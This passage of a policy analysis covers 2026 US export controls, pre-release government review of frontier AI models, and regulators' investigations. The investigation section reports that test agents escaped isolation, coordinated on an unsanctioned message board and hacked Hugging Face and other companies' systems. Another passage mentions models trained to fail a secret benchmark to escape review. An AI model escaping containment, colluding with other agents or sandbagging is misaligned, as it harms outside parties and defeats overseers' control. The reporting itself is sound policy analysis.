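The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Its users were approved partners who already had a version with fewer safeguards, so jailbreaking Fable 5 gave them nothing new. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which would better explain why the order covered it. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. Officials may have had intelligence they could not share, but a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have addressed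 a leak of Mythos.

A short pause for Fable 5 was therefore defensible given what officials knew on June 12. It became harder to defend as the days passed, because the Commerce Department could have checked Anthropic's claim about other models simply by running them.

### Whether export law was the right tool

Lutnick's letter cited the 2018 act's provision on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported offensive abilities give that concern a factual basis. But the risk that Russian military intelligence might use a model is a poor reason to require a license for a Canadian customer, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using such grounds to require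 a license for every foreign person.

The department also had to treat access as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires the release of technology, and cites BIS's 2016 statement that potential access alone is not a release. The government's best answer is that a rival who collects enough of a stronger model's answers can obtain part of the technology by training its own model on them, a process called distillation. The essay responds that giving a foreign person in the United States a program in machine-readable form is not a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

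Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack could arguably be controlled technology. If Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, he thinks the government could try to defend a complete ban on foreign access as a preventive measure. The legal question then depends on the same disputed facts as the security question. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

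Even if the order was lawful, a rule about nationality was badly suited to the danger, because an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak without breaking the rule. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and knew the order would achieve this. Their earlier demand that Anthropic fix or withdraw the models supports the first claim. It is less certain that they knew Anthropic could not check nationality.

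Kessler testified that no interagency review took place and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. In a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick whether the department followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler's testimony answers only part of that question, because he described how is-informed letters work, while Lutnick had also relied on the act's provision for emerging technologies.

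Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define in technical terms the abilities that concern it and publish a control that applies to every developer. That would have been more orderly but slower, and BIS could have used a short, narrow letter in the meantime. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

No court has ruled on the controls, so the Commerce Department keeps the power to impose them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary government review process in the president's June 2 executive order.

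### Whether the order was a reprisal

Some evidence suggests that the order was meant as punishment. Hegseth celebrated it, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. An administration official told Axios, "They screwed us", and said colleagues who had wanted to give the company another chance were now questioning that decision. Officials also resented that Anthropic had enlisted a security expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat".

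The Pentagon dispute does not explain the timing well. The White House had been repairing its relations with Anthropic, and the complaint about Fable 5 came from a major investor in the company. Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection to the dispute. Their denials alone are weak evidence, but the government lifted the order after 18 days without any reported concession on autonomous weapons or surveillance. In late June it also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The order was therefore probably not a reprisal for Anthropic's position on military AI.

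The officials' words suggest they were motivated more by distrust than by revenge. They thought Anthropic had been careless with its list of partners and then dismissive about the jailbreak, which probably made them less willing to accept its technical explanations. A regulator may reasonably consider a company's record. But one person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, since perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible, the solution might be a change of attitude after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". No developer can test its model against that standard, and it favors companies that get on well with the officials in charge.

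### The effect on safety work and foreign staff

The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for 18 days. Rozenshtein warned at the time that controls covering foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The partial permission of June 26 only partly removed this difficulty, because it let foreign employees use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, whose safeguards needed repair.

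The number of people affected is not public. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. The order would have covered a smaller share, since many of these researchers are citizens or permanent residents. The order may have slowed the repair but did not prevent it, since Anthropic finished its new classifier in less than three weeks.

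Outside testers lost access too. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but under the order Anthropic would have needed a license before the institute could test them again. Glasswing partners could no longer use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own software, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for many of them.

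Some of what followed probably helped safety. Government testers will see safeguards earlier, and Anthropic set up a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, based on what an attacker gains and how easily. Officials could have used such a scale on June 12. It is less clear that the new classifier helped, because Anthropic built it to block something it regarded as routine defensive work, and the staff who built it might otherwise have worked on more dangerous weaknesses.

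The order could also discourage people from reporting problems. Amazon did what a responsible tester should do, and as a result Anthropic, in which it had invested at least $13 billion, lost its two best models for more than two weeks. The next tester to find a small flaw may tell only the developer, and the developer may hesitate to tell the government. Anthropic has reduced this risk in its own case by promising Lutnick that it will report significant jailbreaks, but the other developers have made no such promise to him.

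The policy analyst Dean Ball suggested to Fortune (2026) that people who fear AI could threaten humanity might welcome the order because it might slow development. The order restricted access to two finished models but did not forbid Anthropic from training another. Any slowdown would have come mostly from lost revenue and researchers who could not do their jobs. Ball also feared that many Chinese-born researchers at American developers would return to China, where they would presumably keep developing AI.

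Companies in other industries have dealt with deemed exports for decades without excluding all their foreign employees. They use technology control plans, which set out who may see what and under what conditions. Just Security proposes that AI developers do the same, with light checks for most staff and much stricter ones for the few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards. Because a model can produce controlled information on request, the developer would also record prompts and answers. For a few jobs, the developer would still need a license for each foreign employee. Getting these licenses would be slow, particularly for Chinese nationals, who lack the exceptions that cover some technology for citizens of partner countries.

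Administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after the industry objected. Ten days after the president signed that order, the is-informed letter had much the same effect at one company. Lutnick withdrew the letter only for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so foreign researchers at any American developer could still lose access overnight to the next model they work on.

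## Government review before release and investigation after it

The export controls of June 12 were an emergency measure. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that pushed for caution more cooperatively, with developers letting officials examine a powerful model before releasing it. Regulators in the United States and Europe have since begun to investigate developers whose models broke into other companies' systems.

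### The executive order of June 2

Less than two weeks before signing the order, Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). A commentator in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* found the final text almost identical to a leaked draft, except that the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

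Most of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with defending computer systems against attackers who use AI. Hickok (2026) writes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that few people would object to those measures in isolation. Only Section 3 concerns the release of new models.

Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with dangerous knowledge of biology but little hacking ability would fall outside the definition.

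A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get it.

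The 30 days therefore end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before its public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access and no criteria for choosing them.

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The June order gave the leading role in testing to the NSA, which knows more about cyberattacks than the center does but works in secret.

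Section 3 also includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as their authority for requiring a license, but a later clause preserves any powers that other laws give them. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the June 12 controls a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. The controls did contradict the disclaimer's spirit, but they did not breach its text because the Commerce Department relied on export law. The order also gives developers no rights they can enforce in court.

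### OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6

Officials held up OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, before the framework existed. In late June the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, which have no power to forbid a launch, asked the company to release it only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

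OpenAI complied and on June 26 opened the model to about 20 partners instead of the general public. According to Quartz (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Officials cleared a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

The request had a technical basis. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reported that the strongest version roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. It found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some components of an attack, but did not complete a working attack by itself. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and described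 the resulting safeguards as its most robust to date.

OpenAI said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. The 13-day wait may have given the partners time to repair their systems, or it may only have given officials time to catch up. The government published no findings, so other developers cannot tell whether OpenAI's safeguards shortened the wait.

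### A finished framework that few people have read

A White House official said the framework was complete by the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it on August 4 with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The officials told the companies they did not plan to publish it.

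Much of what outsiders know comes from people who attended those meetings and spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are exempt. During the review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Several officials take part, and no single office is responsible. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems.

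There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to fail them on purpose and escape review, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure, because a company could know who reviews its model, how long that takes and how to become a trusted partner without seeing the test questions.

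Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies that officials did not brief may stay out of the process simply because they know too little about it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Allied governments are also uncertain. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

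The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

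### The White House Accord and outside auditors

On September 29 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On December 3 the White House set deadlines for the accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

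An auditor can watch a company continuously, including how it uses models that it never releases, while a release review covers one model for a few weeks. But the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. At first, an auditor may have little to check a company against except the company's own promises, and modest promises are easier to keep. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, which is a familiar problem in financial auditing.

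Dean Ball proposed a partial remedy in *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional in June. Under his plan, the government would license private auditors, who would initially test whether developers follow their own safety plans and later help write common standards. He argued that private bodies can pay technical experts more than agencies can and may be trusted more abroad. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which broadly supports the idea, but he presented the plan as his own.

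### Whether this amounts to licensing

De facto licensing is a system in which release depends in practice on government consent, though no law requires it. People who think the United States now has such a system cite the order of events in June. According to Transformer, an official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its latest models. The Commerce Department then forced the company to withdraw them. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted restrictions it disliked and waited for clearance. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic.

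Kessler's July remark to Congress is better evidence that the process is hardly voluntary. He is in charge of export controls, and he mentioned them as a tool his bureau can use if companies skip the process.

People with very different politics have concluded that the result amounts to licensing. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it "a licensing system in disguise", and Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. OpenAI, however, described its own cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI might well have cooperated without any threat, because it sells to the government and wanted a say in the new framework, but a company that felt threatened would probably have described its cooperation in much the same way.

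The word "licensing" implies more certainty than the system gives developers. An applicant for a license normally knows the conditions and can rely on the license after meeting them. Ball complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to prove, and predicted that officials would refuse every broad release until they had a standard. That prediction was too pessimistic, because officials cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks, before the framework was finished. But the clearance set no public standard for the next model.

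Few of these critics want the government to stay out altogether. Ball considers the security concerns serious and the administration "not at all directionally wrong" to act on them. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer.

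Review before release is meant to prevent harm that an investigation would come too late to stop. If a model finds software flaws faster than anyone can repair them, its release helps attackers immediately, and fining the developer later does not undo the break-ins. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* includes the argument that governments can no longer wait until after release to evaluate such abilities. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* goes further and faults the order for not making review mandatory.

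A short review seems worth the delay for models with serious hacking ability. Ball points out that developers recover much of the cost of training in the few months when a model is still among the best, so each week of delay matters. A company of OpenAI's size can tolerate losing thirteen days. But the June order permits a month's review for each of several models a year, followed by an open-ended period with trusted partners, which would be much harder to absorb.

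### Investigation after something goes wrong

A government review of finished models would probably not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluation group METR (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents, and in August Meta became the third major developer to report that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing, according to Nolan. The harm came from the developers' own tests, which may take place long before a model reaches government reviewers.

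The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

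The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A company deceives its customers if it misleads them about something that matters to their decisions, so investigators have more to check if a developer has made detailed public safety promises than if it has made none. The rule against unfair practices partly offsets this disadvantage for developers that make promises, because it covers serious injuries that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, whatever the company promised.

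On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). This legal theory is better for a careful developer. OpenAI can try to show that its precautions were reasonable or that nobody could have predicted the attack, and if a court rules on those questions, it will have to explain its decision publicly. Other developers could then learn what a court expects of them, though perhaps only years after the tests in question.

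Ball notes that California, New York and Illinois also require frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Outsiders can then hold a company to its framework, but the laws let the company decide most of what goes in it.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission, the EU's executive body, evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other systems.

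The Commission may have trouble applying the act to the incidents that worry it. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the incidents fall under that exemption, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the act would not cover a model that attacks outsiders while its developer is testing it before release, even though it would cover the same model once it was on the market. The Commission could answer that the exemption should not protect tests that harm outsiders, or that a particular model was already on sale.

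### The American, European and Chinese systems

Officials in both the United States and China review finished models before public release, while the EU generally lets developers release first and supervises them afterwards.

| | US release review | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No | Yes, in the AI Act and a code of practice | Mostly, in the 2023 rules and a national standard |
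| Reasons given | The order requires none | The Commission must state its grounds and hear the company before a fine | Officials deal with the applicant privately and publish approvals |
| Appeal | None under the order, though a company can challenge a compulsory measure in court | EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine | Administrative review or a lawsuit, with little practical appeal for companies |
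| Equal treatment | Case by case, with open-weight models exempt | The same main duties for all models above a published threshold | The same filing duty for public services, with provincial offices handling applications |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not need permission to release the model. A provider can argue that its model is safer than the threshold suggests. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, unlike a result on the NSA's benchmark.

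Rules that apply equally to all companies can still be enforced unequally. The reported investigations concern Anthropic and OpenAI, although Meta disclosed a similar breach. The incidents may differ in seriousness, or the Commission may be starting with the companies it knows most about.

China has had a form of prior approval since August 2023. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if they offer the public in mainland China a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this includes most chatbots. The company submits its own test results to a provincial office, and officials also test the service before it can launch. The law calls this a filing, but it is China's version of de facto licensing, with much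 clearer instructions.

A Chinese national standard in force since November 2025 requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions it ought to answer. The last target is sensible because it stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse nearly everything.

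Many of the forbidden questions are political, however. The measures require output to uphold "core socialist values", and the standard deals mainly with illegal content, discrimination, and violations of commercial and personal rights. A model could meet these targets and still be very good at hacking into banks. Chinese law allows companies to contest official decisions, but a developer that needs the same regulator's approval for its next service has good reason not to contest them.

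In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi quotes AI safety researcher Daniel Eth's remark that the United States restricts its frontier AI more than China restricts its own. This was plausible for restrictions on hacking ability in June 2026, but plainly untrue for restrictions on what a chatbot may tell the public about politics.

### When care pays off

The June order selects models for review based on their capabilities, regardless of how well their developers control them. If two companies build models that are equally capable of hacking, both models are covered, even if only one company spends months on jailbreak testing. That company benefits only if officials later consider its safeguards, and it cannot know beforehand whether they will. A published rule that strong test results shorten the review would let companies sell their models sooner by doing safety work.

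The exemption for open-weight models weakens the incentive further. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defends it, arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles, so a single checkpoint would produce paperwork without equal protection. That is fair about supervision after release, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But it makes the period before release more important. If someone finds a jailbreak in a closed model, its developer can add a classifier. The developer of an open model largely can't do this after release, yet only developers of closed models have to consider a government review.

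Letting officials choose trusted partners at their discretion rewards companies with good connections. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to improve their chances of being chosen, according to *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. A careful company may be good at this, but a careless one with better lobbyists could do just as well. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party's committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the other party's committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret criteria would make it hard to detect.

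Investigations that start from a company's own disclosures, as the European ones reportedly would, can discourage companies from being careful. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't look, and if it reports them all, it may seem more dangerous. The AI Act reduces this problem by requiring providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, so failing to report one is itself a violation. The Commission must also consider commitments made under the code of practice when it sets a fine. The FTC and California could achieve something similar by being more lenient with companies that disclose incidents promptly, and by asking companies that report none how hard they looked.

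## What refusing a government costs a developer

When Anthropic first refused the Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause in fall 2025, it risked losing one customer. By February 24, 2026, when Hegseth threatened to exclude the company, it risked losing many of its other customers as well. This larger potential loss matters to a developer deciding whether to keep a limit on use.

### A rule for keeping a limit

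A developer keeps a limit when

C + G > R + P

C is the value the developer places on the limit itself. G is what it gains with other customers and staff by keeping the limit. R is the government revenue it loses, and P is any additional penalty. All four must be in dollars over the same period, here one year.

In an ordinary refusal the government buys elsewhere and P is zero, an outcome that Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted.

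The following numbers are illustrative and may differ from what Anthropic's directors calculated. The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, so R was at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court in California that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least $2 billion. That estimate covers the whole business, so it presumably includes the lost agreement, and subtracting R leaves a P of $1.9 billion. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that Anthropic's lawyer gave a wider range at a hearing, from hundreds of millions to billions. "Hundreds of millions" implies a total of at least $200 million.

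| Situation | R | P | C + G must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Full measures, lowest estimate | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Full measures, "multiple billions" | $100 million | $1.9 billion | $2 billion |

Suppose a developer's C and G total $500 million a year. It keeps the limit in an ordinary refusal, and also if it believes the lowest estimate of its losses. If it expects to lose $2 billion, it gives up the limit, even though it values the limit as much as before.

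A developer has to decide before it knows whether officials will carry out a threat and whether a court will stop them. If p is the chance of suffering the full $1.9 billion penalty, the expected cost of refusing is $100 million plus p times $1.9 billion. The developer in the example should give in once p exceeds about 21 percent. Fast access to a court lowers p, so it helps developers keep their limits even if they never sue. This calculation assumes that the developer cares only about the average outcome. A company that a boycott could bankrupt would probably give in at a much lower risk.

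The rule also treats the demand as a single event. A developer that gives in may invite further demands, and none of the figures account for this reason to refuse.

### What Anthropic's limits were worth to it

C is the hardest term to measure. After Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Taken literally, that statement makes C infinite for those two limits, so no penalty could have worked. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, so it plainly valued those less. But its refusal to drop the last two doesn't show how high C was, because a company that expected to win in court could have refused even with a fairly modest C.

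Anthropic's directors can take C seriously, because the company is a public benefit corporation and outside shareholders who would rather have the Pentagon's money will have little power over it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters after the sale. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic will generally choose a majority of the board.

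Fortune (2026) reported in early March that some investors did not like Amodei's hard line, and that two investment firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, had contacted other investors to look for a solution. One fund manager expected no "real negative impact" because it was "really just one contract". He was right about R, but P was the larger danger.

### How a secondary boycott changes the choice

A developer that refuses a government ordinarily loses what that government buys from it, but a secondary boycott like the one Hegseth announced extends the loss to the developer's sales to anyone who also sells to the military.

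A manufacturer that pays $1 million a year for Claude and earns $50 million a year from the Pentagon will drop Claude if it has to choose, even if it thinks Claude is the best model available and admires Anthropic's limits. The boycott therefore reduces G as well as raising P, because customers who like the limits would lose their Pentagon business by acting on that preference. The government can cause this loss even if it was never a large customer itself.

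Anthropic was unusually exposed to a boycott of this kind. More than 80 percent of its revenue comes from business customers, and more than 1,000 of them spend over $1 million a year on Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. A developer with more of its revenue from consumers would have had less to fear from the same order, because private users have no Pentagon contracts to protect. Anthropic has relatively few private users. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4 percent of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for ChatGPT and 27.4 percent for Google's Gemini.

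### What Anthropic told the court it would lose

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, gave the estimate of multiple billions in a declaration to the court. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that he said the figure accounted for how likely each customer was to take "a maximal reading" of the government's actions. The estimate therefore depended on how frightened customers would be as well as on what the orders legally required. Rao added that the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse" if the measures stood.

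Anthropic also expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, a fear that the US District Court for the Northern District of California reported but did not adopt as a finding. Nobody disputed that defense contractors had begun to review their reliance on Claude before the March injunction, and that many were looking to end it. More than 100 enterprise customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. That agency regulates food and medicines, not weapons, so the president's order to all agencies explains the loss better than the Pentagon's concerns do.

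These loss estimates come from Anthropic, which was seeking an emergency injunction. To get one, a company must show serious harm that money could not easily repair later, so Anthropic had a strong reason to describe the danger fully. Its message to customers was calmer. On March 5, four days before the company sued, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that "the vast majority of our customers are unaffected" and that the Pentagon's letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

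The two statements can both be true, because Amodei was describing the letter's legal scope, while Rao was estimating how all the measures, including Hegseth's much broader post, would affect customers who might not read the letter carefully. But the contrast is a good reason to treat "multiple billions" as the upper part of a range, especially since Anthropic's lawyer put the lower end at hundreds of millions.

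### The cost to other contractors

Companies that had built Claude into their own products also incurred costs, although they had no part in Anthropic's dispute with the government. In a brief to the D.C. Circuit, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations reported terminated contracts, frozen partnerships, and members rebuilding products that already worked.

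Replacing Claude is harder than replacing an ordinary program. Contractors use it to write code for other software and often cannot tell afterwards which lines it helped write. Some also use it to test whether their products meet the government's security standards. The associations said that many members had found no adequate substitute for Claude in some of this work, and that replacing it would take at least six months in some cases.

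The Pentagon allowed exemptions only in rare circumstances. It gave contractors 180 days to certify in writing that they had complied, but the associations said contracting officers were demanding action within days or weeks. Their members also did not know what compliance required. They asked whether Hegseth's order applied to code that Claude had already written for commercial products, and whether a cloud company with military contracts could still offer Claude to customers with no connection to the government.

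The associations supported Anthropic in court and gave no total for their members' costs, so their account is better evidence of the kind of disruption than of its size. The account is still plausible, because a contractor that might have to certify that it does not use Claude has to search for it, even if the order is later found unlawful. Anthropic's revenue does not reflect what contractors spend on this work.

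### What happened to Anthropic's business

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent on the previous quarter, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

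The company's run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, also reflects the change. It was more than $19 billion in early March (Cryptopolitan, *Anthropic shakes off Pentagon beef*, 2026), $47 billion in May (Quartz, 2026), and about $81 billion by October 31, according to a regulatory filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A $2 billion loss would have equaled more than five weeks of revenue at the March rate, but only nine days at the October rate.

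The refusal did not deter investors either. In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion in all and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. It told investors that it was profitable in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026).

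Anthropic's government business did shrink. In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could easily absorb the loss, because government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). R would have been small even if every agency had left for good, so nearly all the danger came from P.

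### Why growth does not show that the measures were harmless

Rao's forecast assumed that all the measures would stay in force, but within four weeks Judge Lin's injunction had blocked all of them except the designation that covers only Pentagon work. The most expensive part of the forecast, in which customers left Anthropic altogether to protect their military contracts, was therefore hardly tested. The revenue figures are better evidence that a quick injunction works than that the measures were mild.

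Demand for AI was also rising for reasons unrelated to the dispute. Anthropic's run rate doubled between late 2025 and early March, before the measures could have had much effect, and the company credited heavier use of its models and its programming tool, Claude Code. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also described a "vertical wall of demand", according to Fortune (2026), although she was responding to a report that OpenAI had missed some internal targets.

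In a market growing this fast, a company can lose billions of dollars in sales and still report record revenue. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned without the measures, which is the right comparison. Growth slowed in the third quarter after revenue more than doubled in the second, but neither fact shows whether the measures hurt Anthropic. Very fast growth usually slows, and the June export controls, a separate measure aimed at stronger safeguards, had also interrupted sales of Anthropic's two best models.

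Anthropic may also have been short of computing power. If so, it could have sold the capacity freed by a departing customer to someone else, so losing that customer would have cost it little at the time. A developer with spare capacity and weaker demand would have lost all of that customer's revenue.

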